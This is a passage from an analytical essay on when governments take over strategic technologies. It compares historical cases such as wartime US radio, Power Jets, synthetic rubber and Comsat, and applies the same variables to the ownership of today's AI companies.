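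Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, treats this kind of difference as a variable for comparing countries. His measure, state-business relations, is the degree to which private commercial interests are subordinate to the state. In liberal market economies, shareholders and other investors control most large companies, while in China the state has many formal and informal ways to direct private capital. Kot uses the measure to explain why American officials fear Chinese technology and does not test whether it predicts takeover. He also warns that his single case study may exaggerate the contrast between the two systems.

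The supplier's condition also matters. Junkers could not pay its debts, French industry was failing to deliver, ministers had lost confidence in Short Brothers, and Rolls-Royce was bankrupt. In each case contracting had stopped working, or looked likely to, and the government had the political and legal means to step in. The 1977 nationalization was different because the government was carrying out a party program. In most of the other cases, the government stepped in when the supplier was failing because it was too important to the military to be allowed to close.

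Adding politics as a seventh variable would not help much with only thirteen cases. All of them come from two countries with strong courts and a long tradition of private enterprise, so politics varies too little among them to measure its effect. Political explanations are also too easy to find once the outcome is known. It is better to treat the results as applying only to countries where a government needs a law, money and public support to take a company. A country that loses those restraints could behave quite differently.

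### Weapons and inputs

Some technologies are weapons, while others are used to produce nearly everything, including weapons. A nuclear bomb has no civilian customers, so a state can monopolize it without taking anything away from ordinary business. Every arms factory needs electricity, but a government can keep a bomber design secret without owning power stations. It can leave the early stages of production open and guard only the last few, where general-purpose materials and parts become a weapon.

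For an input, then, state ownership is costly and adds little security. Not every weapon is state-owned, however. American companies have built fighter aircraft for more than a century, and the government controls them by being almost their only legal customer and by deciding which foreign governments may buy. Taking over the production of a weapon costs the rest of the economy less than taking over an input, but contracting also works better for weapons, because the seller cannot sell elsewhere without the government's approval.

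Many technologies fall between these two extremes, and officials may struggle to tell whether a buyer plans a civilian or military use. Kot calls the ease of telling these uses apart "dual-use distinguishability". It is high for a tank and low for an advanced computer chip, which looks the same whether it serves a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, governments tend to impose broader controls, as Kot shows with American exports to China. From the 1990s, Washington's policy was to approve sales for civilian uses and block those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. That required officials to know who the real user was. As it became harder to separate Chinese companies from the armed forces, American officials found the distinction unworkable and moved toward restrictions on the whole country. The rules of October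 7, 2022 limited exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

Kot argues that officials consider who controls the companies that make a technology, as well as the technology's physical characteristics. He points out that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips troubles the United States much less than China's progress does, although the chips have the same military uses.

His evidence concerns trade restrictions and may not apply directly to domestic ownership. A government that can't separate a technology's military uses from its civilian ones may also be tempted to control the whole technology at home. But such broad control would burden every civilian user. Low distinguishability therefore makes broad regulation more likely, but it could make takeover either more or less likely.

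### Scoring AI

The Pentagon already wanted AI when general-purpose AI models emerged around 2020. Leung describes several of its earlier programs. In a 2017 memorandum, the Pentagon set up Project Maven, a team charged with speeding up the military's use of big data and machine learning, and argued that the department had to integrate AI across its operations to keep its advantage over adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a $2 billion AI campaign in 2018, and the department opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the same year.

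AI counts as militarily salient at birth under the coding rules, but only narrowly. Defense officials were asking for AI in writing and paying for its development. But Project Maven at first focused mainly on software to pick out objects in drone footage, and private laboratories developed large language models for other reasons. A stricter coder who counted only requests for language models would not classify AI as salient at birth.

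AI's current salience is much clearer. Grogan cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude models during an operation in Venezuela in January 2026, through a defense platform from the software company Palantir. The process of bringing the models into Amazon's secret and top-secret cloud services had begun in late 2024. He also describes how military dependence spreads through the supply chain. Defense contractors build their own systems on top of a commercial model, so a change in the developer's policy or a service interruption can affect many systems at once, including some whose users have never dealt with the developer.

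Most military AI looks like an input rather than a finished weapon. A general model becomes useful to an intelligence analyst or a logistics officer only when combined with classified data, secure computers and trained staff, all of which the government already controls. Cyber operations are the main exception. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is close to being a weapon as delivered, because an attacker needs little more than the model and a network connection. The same ability helps companies find and fix flaws in their own products, so the military and civilian uses are almost impossible to separate.

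Kot cites a framework by Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI, that explains why this is likely to get worse. Hickey argues that distinguishability depends on a model's inputs, its capabilities, the tasks users give it and where they deploy it. Officials can't infer intent from data, algorithms or computing power because these have too many uses, and more capable models are easier to adapt from one use to another. Officials can learn something from who the user is and where the model runs, but by then the developer has already built it.

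AI resembles aircraft in its importance to the armed forces, but the Pentagon has much less leverage as a buyer of AI. American aircraft makers depended on military orders, which gave officials enormous influence over them without ownership. Anthropic, by contrast, had annualized revenue of about $9 billion by the end of 2025, according to Grogan, while its main Pentagon agreement that year was capped at $200 million. A company in that position can afford to reject military terms it dislikes, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Officials who can't get their way as customers have more reason to use legal compulsion, even if they don't want to own the company.

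## War: emergency powers and what happens when they end

War makes it much easier for a government to compel companies when it can't get what it wants as a customer. Legislatures often pass emergency seizure powers in advance, so officials can use them the day war begins. Urgency makes slow negotiation look irresponsible. Military budgets grow so fast that a ministry can buy a company, or build it a factory, with little debate. Governments also set patent disputes aside so that manufacturers can use one another's inventions. The public mostly accepts these measures because it expects them to end with the war.

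How much control a state keeps after a war probably depends on whether the technology originated in the war or already had private owners. The first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942 as part of an Army project, so in 1945 there was no private owner to return it to. Radio and the jet engine began in peacetime, under private companies with shareholders and patents to defend. Synthetic rubber falls in between, because private companies developed the chemistry but the state owned the wartime industry.

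### American radio

Before the United States entered the First World War, the US Navy already wanted to own the country's coastal radio stations. In December 1916, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels recommended that Congress buy every commercial station within two years and license no new ones (Howeth 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). His main technical argument was that stations transmitting at the same time could drown one another out. For this reason, he called radio a "natural Government monopoly" in a letter he drafted in March 1917 but never sent (Daniels 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*). The Navy also distrusted the largest operator, American Marconi, because it was a subsidiary of a British company. American Marconi led the opposition to the bill, which was still in committee when the United States broke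 off relations with Germany in February 1917.

By then the Navy had already taken over two stations under the rules of neutrality. President Wilson had forbidden stations on American soil to help either side in the European war, and the Navy sent censors to enforce the order. In September 1914 it moved into a German station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, whose owners had failed to get a license, and in July 1915 it took control of another at Sayville, New York. It also closed American Marconi's station on Nantucket for almost four months after the company resisted censorship. *Inventing American Broadcasting* (Douglas, 1987) describes how naval officers leaked stories about Sayville to the press and used public anger at German submarine attacks to justify the takeover.

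Wilson ordered the full takeover on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war (State Department, *Executive Order No. 2585*, 1917). The order relied on the Radio Act of 1912, which let the president close private stations or put a government department in charge of them "in time of war or public peril or disaster," with just compensation to the owners. On April 7 the Navy took over the commercial stations it wanted and closed the rest. Douglas counts 53 taken and 28 closed, while a naval report from soon after the war gives 59 taken. White notes in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)* that private citizens could not legally keep even a working receiver.

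#### Patents

Before the war, patents made it almost impossible to build good radio equipment legally. In September 1916 a court found that American Marconi and the inventor Lee de Forest each held rights needed for the three-element vacuum tube, the best available amplifier, so neither could make it without the other's consent. The Navy's suppliers kept building equipment anyway, because lower courts had ruled that a patent owner could sue only the government over equipment made for the government. On March 4, 1918, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, and manufacturers threatened to stop production.

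Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, wrote to de Forest's company within weeks to accept some of the government's responsibility for patent claims. Howeth reports that Congress then passed a law on July 1 that made suing the United States the patent owner's only remedy. Douglas credits this truce with rapid improvements in the vacuum tube, because engineers could combine the best components regardless of who owned the rights.

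Seven companies later claimed a total of $14.86 million from the government, and 17 other claimants did not specify an amount. In 1921 a government board recommended awards totaling about $2.87 million, or 7 percent of what the government had spent on radio apparatus since 1910. Marconi cut its list of infringed patents from 350 to 4 once it understood how the board would judge them. Congress tabled the bills to pay these awards and left the matter to the Court of Claims, which eventually settled nearly all the cases.

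#### The failed monopoly

The Navy controlled the stations but did not own them, so Daniels began buying them. In May 1918 the Navy paid $1.6 million for the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, after hearing that Marconi wanted them. In November it paid American Marconi $1.4 million for its low-power coastal and ship stations. By December the Navy owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918).

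Daniels thought these purchases would make permanent control hard to refuse, but they helped defeat it. The House committee handling his bill had declined to fund such purchases in 1917, and its members were furious to learn in December 1918 that he had used general naval funds instead. The Republicans had just won control of both houses of Congress. Voters had also recently seen the government manage other industries. After it took over the Bell telephone system in July 1918, long-distance rates rose 20 percent and the system still lost more than $13 million. Douglas argues that Congress and the public judged the radio bill by those results and ignored the Navy's good record with radio.

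The committee unanimously tabled the bill on January 16, 1919. In July Wilson approved the return of the stations that the Navy had seized, which took effect on March 1, 1920. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought, and Congress soon let it carry commercial messages in places without adequate private service.

#### RCA as a substitute

Most naval officers had given up on a government monopoly by early 1919, but they still wanted to keep long-distance radio out of British control. The parent Marconi company was offering General Electric just over $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters then available. At a meeting in April, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper persuaded General Electric's directors not to sell. General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the machine and now had no customer for it, so the officers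 suggested that the company start its own radio service.

The Navy and General Electric drafted an agreement under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly. Daniels would not sign it without consulting the Cabinet and Congress, and General Electric went ahead without him. Howeth writes that the British directors sold their shares in American Marconi in September 1919 partly because they believed Congress might legislate against foreign control. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was incorporated on October 17 and took over American Marconi's business and staff a month later. The patent pool followed because RCA and General Electric still lacked several patent rights needed for a complete radio system.

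Bullard told General Electric that President Wilson personally wanted an American company. The evidence for this is weak, because nobody examined Wilson's part until 1929, after both men had died. RCA's rules are better documented. Only American citizens could be directors or officers, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. RCA also invited the government to send a naval officer to its board meetings. Wilson approved Bullard for this role in January 1920, and Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings.

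This arrangement gave the Navy an American operator with no loyalty to London, which was what it had most wanted from ownership, and left the running costs and commercial risk with private shareholders. RCA had close ties to the government, but its founding counts as a release under the coding rules because the Navy could advise the company but not direct it.

### Power Jets

The British government took over Power Jets, the country's pioneering jet engine company, without using an emergency seizure power. It was already involved in the company because Frank Whittle, the engine's inventor, was a serving officer in the Royal Air Force. The Air Ministry was a party to the January 1936 agreement that created Power Jets, which was incorporated that March. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002) says that a quarter of Whittle's interest went to the Crown and that the government could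 use his patents for free.

Power Jets ran its first engine on April 12, 1937, more than two years before the war, with very little money. The investment firm behind the company agreed to put in £2,000, with an option on a further £18,000, but soon said it could not go beyond £5,000 in all. The first ministry contract, signed in March 1938, was worth another £5,000. Three months later the company was down to £1,200, according to the chronology *Power Jets a brief resumé*. Official secrecy was also making it harder to find private investors, which helped make the company dependent on state money.

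The war made Power Jets almost completely dependent on the government, its only customer. In April 1940 the government ordered production engines from other companies and limited Power Jets to research. It later paid for the company's new factory at Whetstone. Rover, the carmaker given the main production job, quarreled with Whittle over design changes and made slow progress. Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet engine work around the start of 1943.

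Whittle proposed in April 1943 that the state nationalize the whole gas turbine industry. He argued that only the shareholders of Power Jets had risked private money, while other companies had received its patents and know-how along with government contracts. Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, decided to nationalize Power Jets alone, and Whittle objected.

Cripps described his method to Parliament in April 1944. He had told the directors that the government would soon take back its factory to create a national research center, which would leave the company idle until the end of the war, and had offered to buy them out instead. He called this an offer made in appreciation of the company's position (Hansard, 1944). A week later, a member asked whether the government would treat inventions owned by bigger companies the same way, and Cripps replied that this was "not a policy"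 but a specific case (Hansard, 1944). The directors had little choice because the government owned the building. The German ministry had similarly first gained a hold over Junkers through the company's debts.

The Treasury at first refused to pay more than £100,000. The directors accepted £135,000 in January 1944, after the ministry rejected arbitration. Grace's Guide's *Power Jets* gives the final sum as £135,563 10s. Accounts date the nationalization to either March or April 1944. Negotiations ended on March 28, but the shareholders had not voted on the deal by April 26, so March is when the deal was agreed, not completed.

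Whittle received none of that money because he had given his shares to the state. The Otago Daily Times' *Jet Inventor* (1948) reported that he had turned down £48,000 for them because he thought payment would embarrass him in his work as a government technician. He received an interim award of £10,000 in April 1944. In May 1948 a royal commission on awards to inventors raised it to £100,000, nearly three-quarters of what the state had paid for the rest of the company.

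#### Why production stayed private

By 1944 the British government could no longer take over the jet engine by buying one company, because several private firms were already developing engines under government contract. According to Hansard, Cripps promised these firms the results of the new center's research. Taking over production would have meant nationalizing Rolls-Royce, de Havilland and other firms while the Royal Air Force was waiting for its first jets.

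After the war a Labour government, which was nationalizing coal and the railways, kept the same division of labor. In April 1946 the minister of supply, John Wilmot, said that the professional engine industry had large resources that it could expand quickly if needed. He compared the arrangement to the one for aircraft, where the state did basic research and private companies designed and built the planes (Hansard 1946). Because his government had no general objection to public ownership, its choice is stronger evidence that officials thought private firms were better at making engines.

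The state lost many of the people it had bought Power Jets to get. Whittle resigned in January 1946, and 16 senior engineers followed when the government turned the company into a research establishment. They wanted to build engines to their own designs, which the new establishment could not do. Shepherd (1946), in *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, thought that an independent Power Jets would have kept its monopoly, but that jet engines would have advanced more slowly.

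The state's purchase of Power Jets counts as a takeover. Ten years later the state still owned the research establishment, but private companies built the engines. Coding the case as a lasting takeover of the jet engine therefore confuses the company with the technology.

### The ratchet thesis

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, is the best-known account of what happens to emergency powers. Higgs argues that the American government expands in each major crisis and shrinks afterward, but not to the size and scope it would have had without the crisis. Government therefore enters the next emergency at a higher level and grows in steps, like a ratchet.

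Higgs focuses more on the scope of government authority than on spending. Emergency agencies leave behind staff, laws and court rulings that later officials can use. People also get used to powers they would once have resisted, and he treats this change in ideology as the most important legacy. In his account, a crisis alone is not enough to expand government authority. The depression of the 1890s produced little lasting expansion because leading politicians and judges still believed in limited government.

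An agency created to finance one war made it easier for the US government to act in the next two emergencies. Congress created the War Finance Corporation in 1918 to lend to industries needed for the war, and in 1932 used it as a model for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to failing banks and railroads. In 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up the Defense Plant Corporation to build the government's wartime factories.

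American radio fits the thesis poorly in terms of ownership. The Navy had almost complete control in 1918 but lost most of it by March 1920, and wartime experience had turned the public against government management, which is nearly the reverse of the ideological change Higgs describes. Legal powers fit the thesis better. The patent law of July 1918 outlived the war, and its successor still lets the US government use any patented invention without the owner's permission if it pays compensation. The Navy's authority to carry commercial messages, which Congress first granted for two years in 1920, became permanent in 1927.

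It is hard to know how much of this the war caused. The Navy had carried some commercial traffic since 1912, and Congress had already tried to direct patent claims to the Court of Claims with a 1910 law. Congress passed the broader radio law of 1927 largely because broadcasters were interfering with one another's signals. Testing the thesis requires an estimate of how the law would have developed in peacetime, which a single industry cannot provide.

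Power Jets is a clearer case of lasting expansion, though a small one. Cripps told Parliament from the start that the research center would be permanent, and it was. But Britain already had government aircraft laboratories, and the new center absorbed the gas turbine division of one of them. The state gained a larger research establishment and left manufacturing in private hands.

In both cases governments kept specific powers and facilities after the war more easily than they kept an industry. A patent law costs the state little until officials use it, and few voters notice it. Running a national network or an engine industry requires a budget every year, and private companies that want the business back will lobby against state control. The ratchet thesis is therefore more useful for predicting the state's powers in a future emergency than for predicting which industries it will keep when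 the current one ends.

### *Youngstown* and the limits on the president

Wilson could take over radio in a day because Congress had passed a law for that purpose five years earlier. President Truman had no such law when he seized most of the American steel industry on April 8, 1952. The country was fighting in Korea, and Truman feared that an impending steelworkers' strike would cause a shortage of weapons. He ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills. The companies' managers were to keep running them for the government.

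The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure. Two laws allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but its lawyers admitted it had not met them. Black also rejected the argument that the president could seize the mills as commander in chief, because keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers.

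Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which described three situations. A president who acts with the approval of Congress has the most power. If Congress has said nothing, the outcome is uncertain and depends on circumstances. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power. Jackson put Truman in this last group because Congress had laid down three procedures for such disputes and Truman had used none of them. Black and Justice Felix Frankfurter also pointed out that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

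The ruling matters for technology because it came during a war and concerned steel, which every weapon needed. If a president could not seize factories on his own authority under those conditions, a general claim that AI is vital to national security is unlikely to be enough. AI companies would also have time to go to court, as the steelmakers did within hours.

*Youngstown* does not limit what Congress can authorize, however, and Congress can act quickly in an emergency. It also leaves the government free to apply pressure without seizing anything. Daniels bought stations from willing sellers, and Cripps threatened to reclaim a factory that the state already owned. A modern government could withhold contracts, export licenses or access to public land and power until a company agreed to its terms.

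Some emergency laws remain in force after the emergency ends. The Defense Production Act, which American officials threatened to use against an AI company in 2026, dates from the first months of the Korean War. It originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953 and kept the power to put defense orders ahead of others. By contrast, the Communications Act of 1934 extended the radio seizure power to threats of war and other national emergencies. That power still applies to transmitters, but no equivalent law covers AI models.

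### Scoring AI

AI did not emerge in wartime under the coding rules, which count only wars that mobilize the economy. American troops were still in Afghanistan when general-purpose models appeared around 2020, but the government did not ration materials or convert civilian factories for that war. Dating modern AI a few years earlier or later would not change the coding.

The United States has used force abroad in 2026, beginning with the operation in Venezuela in January. Russia and Ukraine were at war as the year began, and Ukraine was using American weapons. These conflicts made the military more interested in AI, but none has put the American economy on a war footing. Defense spending has been roughly 3 percent of GDP in recent years, compared with about 14 percent at the height of the Korean War and more than a third near the end of the Second World War.

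Rivalry with China is a harder case because it has produced some of the effects of war, especially urgency, money and trade controls. In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over rival countries' progress in AI and other sensitive technologies. The order led to limits on American investment abroad, but it gave officials no power over the ownership of American AI companies and asked very little of the public.

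The coding rules do not count the Cold War as a war because technologies from that period had different outcomes. The government developed GPS and stopped private work on gas centrifuges, but integrated circuits and public-key cryptography stayed in private hands. The best argument for counting the Cold War is that it changed what Americans would accept in peacetime. It kept military budgets high for four decades and supported a large system of official secrecy.

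AI therefore scores no on wartime emergence. A war between the United States and China would not change that score, because AI already has private owners. Its position would resemble radio's in 1917. Radio's owners got their stations back because the fighting ended on a known date, an election had just changed the majority in Congress, and officials could no longer claim that control was necessary. A long cold conflict has no armistice, so emergency controls adopted during one could last much longer than the Navy's control of radio did.

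## Capital intensity: who can pay

Controls that continue after a war need funding every year. The cost of a technology can make state ownership more or less likely.

High costs make state takeover more likely when private investors cannot raise the money or, more often, will not risk it. They may doubt that customers will ever repay them, or expect most of the benefit to go to the armed forces and the public. A government can borrow against future taxes, survive a large loss, and accept protection from an enemy as a sufficient return. It normally owns the factories it pays for.

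High capital costs protect private investors from state takeover once they have paid those costs. A government that takes over their company owes them compensation based on its market value, which can be many times what they spent. The government must also pay the company's ongoing costs, and if it spends less on new equipment than foreign rivals do, the industry will soon become obsolete.

Total cost alone is therefore a poor predictor of takeover. Private investors' willingness to pay matters more, but the coding rule compares cost with GDP and does not measure that willingness. In 1940 American companies would not build a synthetic rubber industry at their own risk, while twenty years later AT&T, the national telephone company, was eager to pay for communications satellites.

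### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 deprived the United States of 97 percent of its natural rubber (Field 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). Most rubber went into tires, for which there was no good substitute. The national stockpile peaked that April at about 634,000 long tons, less than the country had used in 1941.

American companies already knew how to make synthetic rubber. The most useful kind combined styrene, which chemical companies already sold, with butadiene, a gas that can be made from petroleum or alcohol. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American patent rights through its agreements with IG Farben. But synthetic rubber cost more than natural rubber and was worse for most purposes, so a large plant might be nearly worthless unless war cut off the natural supply, in which case it would be indispensable.

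The original idea was to finance synthetic rubber privately. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959) describes a Standard Oil plan for a joint company that industry would own, run and, if necessary, pay for. Standard would hold 51 percent of the common stock and offer the rest to tire makers. In August 1940, a government committee proposed a program to produce 100,000 tons a year, at a cost of about $100 million. The money would have to come from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, controlled by Jesse Jones, a Texas businessman who dreaded bad loans.

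Jones cut the program to $25 million. By his account, President Roosevelt had complained that the wealthy rubber companies "ought to build their own plants," but American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* notes another version in which Jones suggested the lower figure himself. His agency then tried to share the cost. Each company would name a fixed price per pound, and the agency would buy the rubber at that price and resell it at the market price of natural rubber. It would also pay up to 75 percent of construction costs. Officials thought the bids were too high, and in early 1941 they abandoned the scheme and offered instead to finance four tiny pilot plants.

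In May 1941, under pressure from the companies and defense production officials, Jones agreed that the government would pay for all the synthetic rubber plants and own them. The state became the owner because nobody else would carry the risk. The loss of natural rubber cannot be the reason, because it followed Pearl Harbor, more than six months later. That loss does explain why the program's target rose from 40,000 tons a year to 800,000.

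The government eventually financed nearly all of 51 plants, which cost about $700 million to build. That was roughly 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1942, well above the threshold for a capital-intensive technology. Running them cost about $2 million a day. Field estimates that building the plants and running them for two years cost more than $2 billion, as much as the Manhattan Project.

Much of this expense was avoidable. Field calculates that before the war the government could have bought and stored enough natural rubber to replace the entire wartime output of synthetic rubber for about $780 million. His estimate assumes that growers would have sold an extra 1.34 million tons at 20 cents a pound, whereas Jones believed that larger orders would lead them to demand higher prices. Stockpiling would have been cheaper than the synthetic program even at twice Field's estimate, but officials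 put it off until they could no longer buy the rubber.

#### Ownership without expertise

Companies built the plants, leased them for a dollar a year, ran them for a fee and made most of the technical decisions. In Solo's view, the government acted as a banker, seeking the best bargain with each company and never planning the industry as a whole. A committee that Roosevelt appointed in 1942 found that the responsible agency relied on one part-time technical adviser and on committees drawn from industry. Jones, who had approved a program based mainly on petroleum, told Roosevelt's committee he had not known that rubber could be made from alcohol.

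The choice of petroleum was nearly disastrous. Petroleum suited the oil companies, which hoped for a market after the war, and was cheaper in the long run, but the plants were complicated and opened late. In 1943 the alcohol plants, with a third of the planned capacity, supplied 83 percent of the butadiene for the main type of synthetic rubber. Field doubts that the Normandy landings could have gone ahead in June 1944 without the alcohol plants.

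The program still counts as a takeover, but Solo's account shows how little control ownership can bring when only the contractors understand the machinery.

#### The sale of 1955

In the Rubber Act of 1948, Congress declared that government ownership of the synthetic rubber plants should end "whenever consistent with national security" (U.S. Congress, 1948). But it also required the government to keep enough plants to make 600,000 long tons of general-purpose rubber a year until Congress adopted a plan for selling them.

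The government sold most of its styrene plants soon after the war because styrene had many other uses, but at first few buyers wanted the plants that made the rubber itself, now that natural rubber was back on the market. In a message to Congress reproduced by the American Presidency Project (1950), President Truman said that general-purpose synthetic rubber probably could not compete if natural rubber became much cheaper. He wanted to sell the plants, but he also wanted the president to have the power to make manufacturers use synthetic rubber. The Korean War then delayed the sale.

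By 1953 the commercial market was larger and a Republican administration was in office. That August Congress passed a law to sell the government's rubber plants, and a three-member commission spent seven months negotiating with bidders. In early 1955 Time reported that the government was selling its 27 plants, which had cost $500 million and had a book value of $160 million. The buyers had to promise that for ten years they would be able to resume making rubber within 180 days of a government request. Solo thought this promise was weak because the buyers might not find the workers and materials in an emergency.

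Most of the plants went to the companies that had been running them. All but one of the plants that combined butadiene and styrene attracted a single bid, from the operator. Outsiders bid for butadiene plants, but previous operators or their affiliates won seven of the eight. These companies had the trained staff, and many owned the refinery next door. They had also built their own patented processes into the government's plants. Standard Oil alone listed 163 patents on butyl, the rubber used in inner tubes, and a rival buyer could not tell how much it would owe for using them. Solo suspected that the companies might also have agreed not to bid against one another, though he had no proof.

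Canada's experience suggests that the American outcome was not inevitable. The Canadian government had also built a synthetic rubber plant in Sarnia, Ontario, during the war and hired private companies to run it. When it found no buyer, it set up a state-owned corporation with its own board and staff. By 1951 the corporation had replaced all the private operators. It developed profitable specialty products and paid dividends to the Treasury.

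Both countries used the same technology, and both governments had paid for their plants. Canada built an organization that could run its plant, while the United States left the knowledge of how to run its plants with its contractors and waited until they were willing to buy them. Solo doubted that the Canadian method would have suited the whole American industry, since a single company would have had a monopoly. But the comparison suggests that paying for an industry is not enough to keep it in state hands.

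### Communications satellites

AT&T had good reason to pay for a satellite. The first transatlantic telephone cable, laid in 1956, cost $30 million to $50 million and could carry 36 calls at once. John Pierce, an engineer at the company's Bell Laboratories, estimated in the mid-1950s that a satellite could carry about 1,000, and he wondered whether such a satellite would be worth a billion dollars (Whalen, *Communications Satellites*). In 1960 AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch an experimental satellite, intending to follow it quickly with a commercial system, but the government had no policy for handling such a request.

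AT&T designed and built Telstar with its own money and paid NASA to launch it in July 1962. It still needed the government, because the rockets that put early communications satellites into orbit were adapted from taxpayer-funded missiles. Meanwhile, NASA was paying RCA and Hughes Aircraft to build competing designs.

In July 1961, a year before the launch, President Kennedy called for federal involvement in satellite communications. He accepted private ownership on conditions that included serving parts of the world where service would be unprofitable. In Congress, Senator Robert Kerr wanted to leave the business to the communications companies, while a group of liberal senators wanted the government to own it. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* describes the result as a compromise between these two positions.

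The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created Comsat, a private company with a public mission. Comsat raised $200 million, reserving half its shares for telephone and telegraph companies and selling the rest to the public. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, and the shareholders elected the others. AT&T became the largest shareholder but did not control the company.

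Comsat is a borderline case under the definition of takeover, but it is more accurately called a release with unusually strict conditions. Congress closed international satellite service to every American company except Comsat, so AT&T could not run the system it had pioneered. But private shareholders owned Comsat and chose most of its board, and the state did not acquire Telstar or decide which satellites Comsat would buy.

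#### Monopoly or cost?

Fear of monopoly explains most of this arrangement. AT&T was already the country's only international telephone carrier, and officials worried because this private company could pay for satellites itself. A NASA account quoted in the article *Telstar* concluded that, given the company's position and its readiness to spend large sums, "commercial satellite utilization would very likely become AT&T utilization."

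Congress had to restrain AT&T, and Comsat raised its $200 million from investors without needing public funds, so a shortage of private money was not the problem. That sum was about 0.03 percent of American GDP, so communications satellites do not count as capital-intensive under the coding rules. The first system needed far fewer satellites than planners had expected, but investors had put up the money before they knew that.

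Cost still had an indirect influence. A satellite system was too expensive for most companies, so AT&T was the most likely owner. AT&T could also pass the expense on to its telephone customers, who had no other provider. Joseph Pelton, a specialist in satellite communications, told SpaceNews that the company would have done so and was not very concerned about the cost. Because the public had paid for the rockets, members of Congress could object to giving the benefits to one company.

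Keeping AT&T from taking control had at least one practical benefit. Comsat rejected a joint proposal from AT&T and RCA for satellites in medium orbit, partly because of cost, and chose a Hughes design that stayed above one point on the Earth. Comsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965. According to Whalen, it offered almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables at about a tenth of the price. AT&T might have made the same choice eventually, but it had invested heavily in the medium-orbit design.

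### Scoring AI

AI counts as capital-intensive. One-tenth of a percent of American GDP is now about $30 billion, and Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI, but data centers and their equipment account for most of its growth.

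The answer is less certain at AI's birth, the date the coding rules use. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at only a few million dollars, and few people had then published a figure for the cost of bringing such models into general use. A strict coder could therefore score AI as "no", but the rule is based on the cost of full use, and a technology meant to serve hundreds of millions of people was always going to need a great many computers.

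Private investors have so far been willing to pay for AI. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, its customers around the world spend more than $400 billion a year on its data-center products. The US government spends roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development, about half of it military.

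Buying the leading AI developers would also be expensive. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. These valuations are too old to show what the companies would cost now, but together they nearly equaled a year of American defense spending ($900 billion to $1 trillion). The purchase price would not cover the many data centers that belong to other companies.

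#### The cost of a single model

Training one model costs much less than running an AI business. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training computation were usually too high, and that better algorithms contributed most to recent gains in capability.

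Performing 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, less than a hundredth of the threshold for capital intensity. This estimate assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for a good AI chip of 2022, and costs $2 per hour. The work would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about ten months on 10,000 chips. The estimate excludes salaries, data, failed attempts and the many experiments that come before the final run. Even so, Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

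High spending therefore protects AI companies as businesses better than it protects any one model. The US government could easily afford a training run of this size, but it would also need the algorithms and people who know how to use them. If money is not the main obstacle, a government that wants its own model may find it cheaper to hire researchers, or to pay a company to train one, than to buy the company. The first would be a state-led project and the second a contract, so neither would count as a takeover.

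#### Would a funding crisis lead to state ownership?

Private willingness to pay could change quickly. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that a leading index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

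Share prices can fall without causing a funding crisis. Nvidia's revenue doubled from a year earlier even as its industry's shares were falling. A crisis would begin if lenders stopped financing data centers, or if investors refused more money to a developer that was spending more than it earned. Private owners would then lose much of the protection that high cost had given them, because they would need outside money and the government could buy their company for less.

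State rescue would become more likely, especially if the armed forces depended on the failing company. The British government bought Rolls-Royce in 1971 largely for that reason. But Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft could buy a struggling AI developer instead, unless competition authorities objected. All three have large profits from other businesses and already own shares in the leading developers. A bankruptcy court could also sell the models and computers to new owners while the service kept running.

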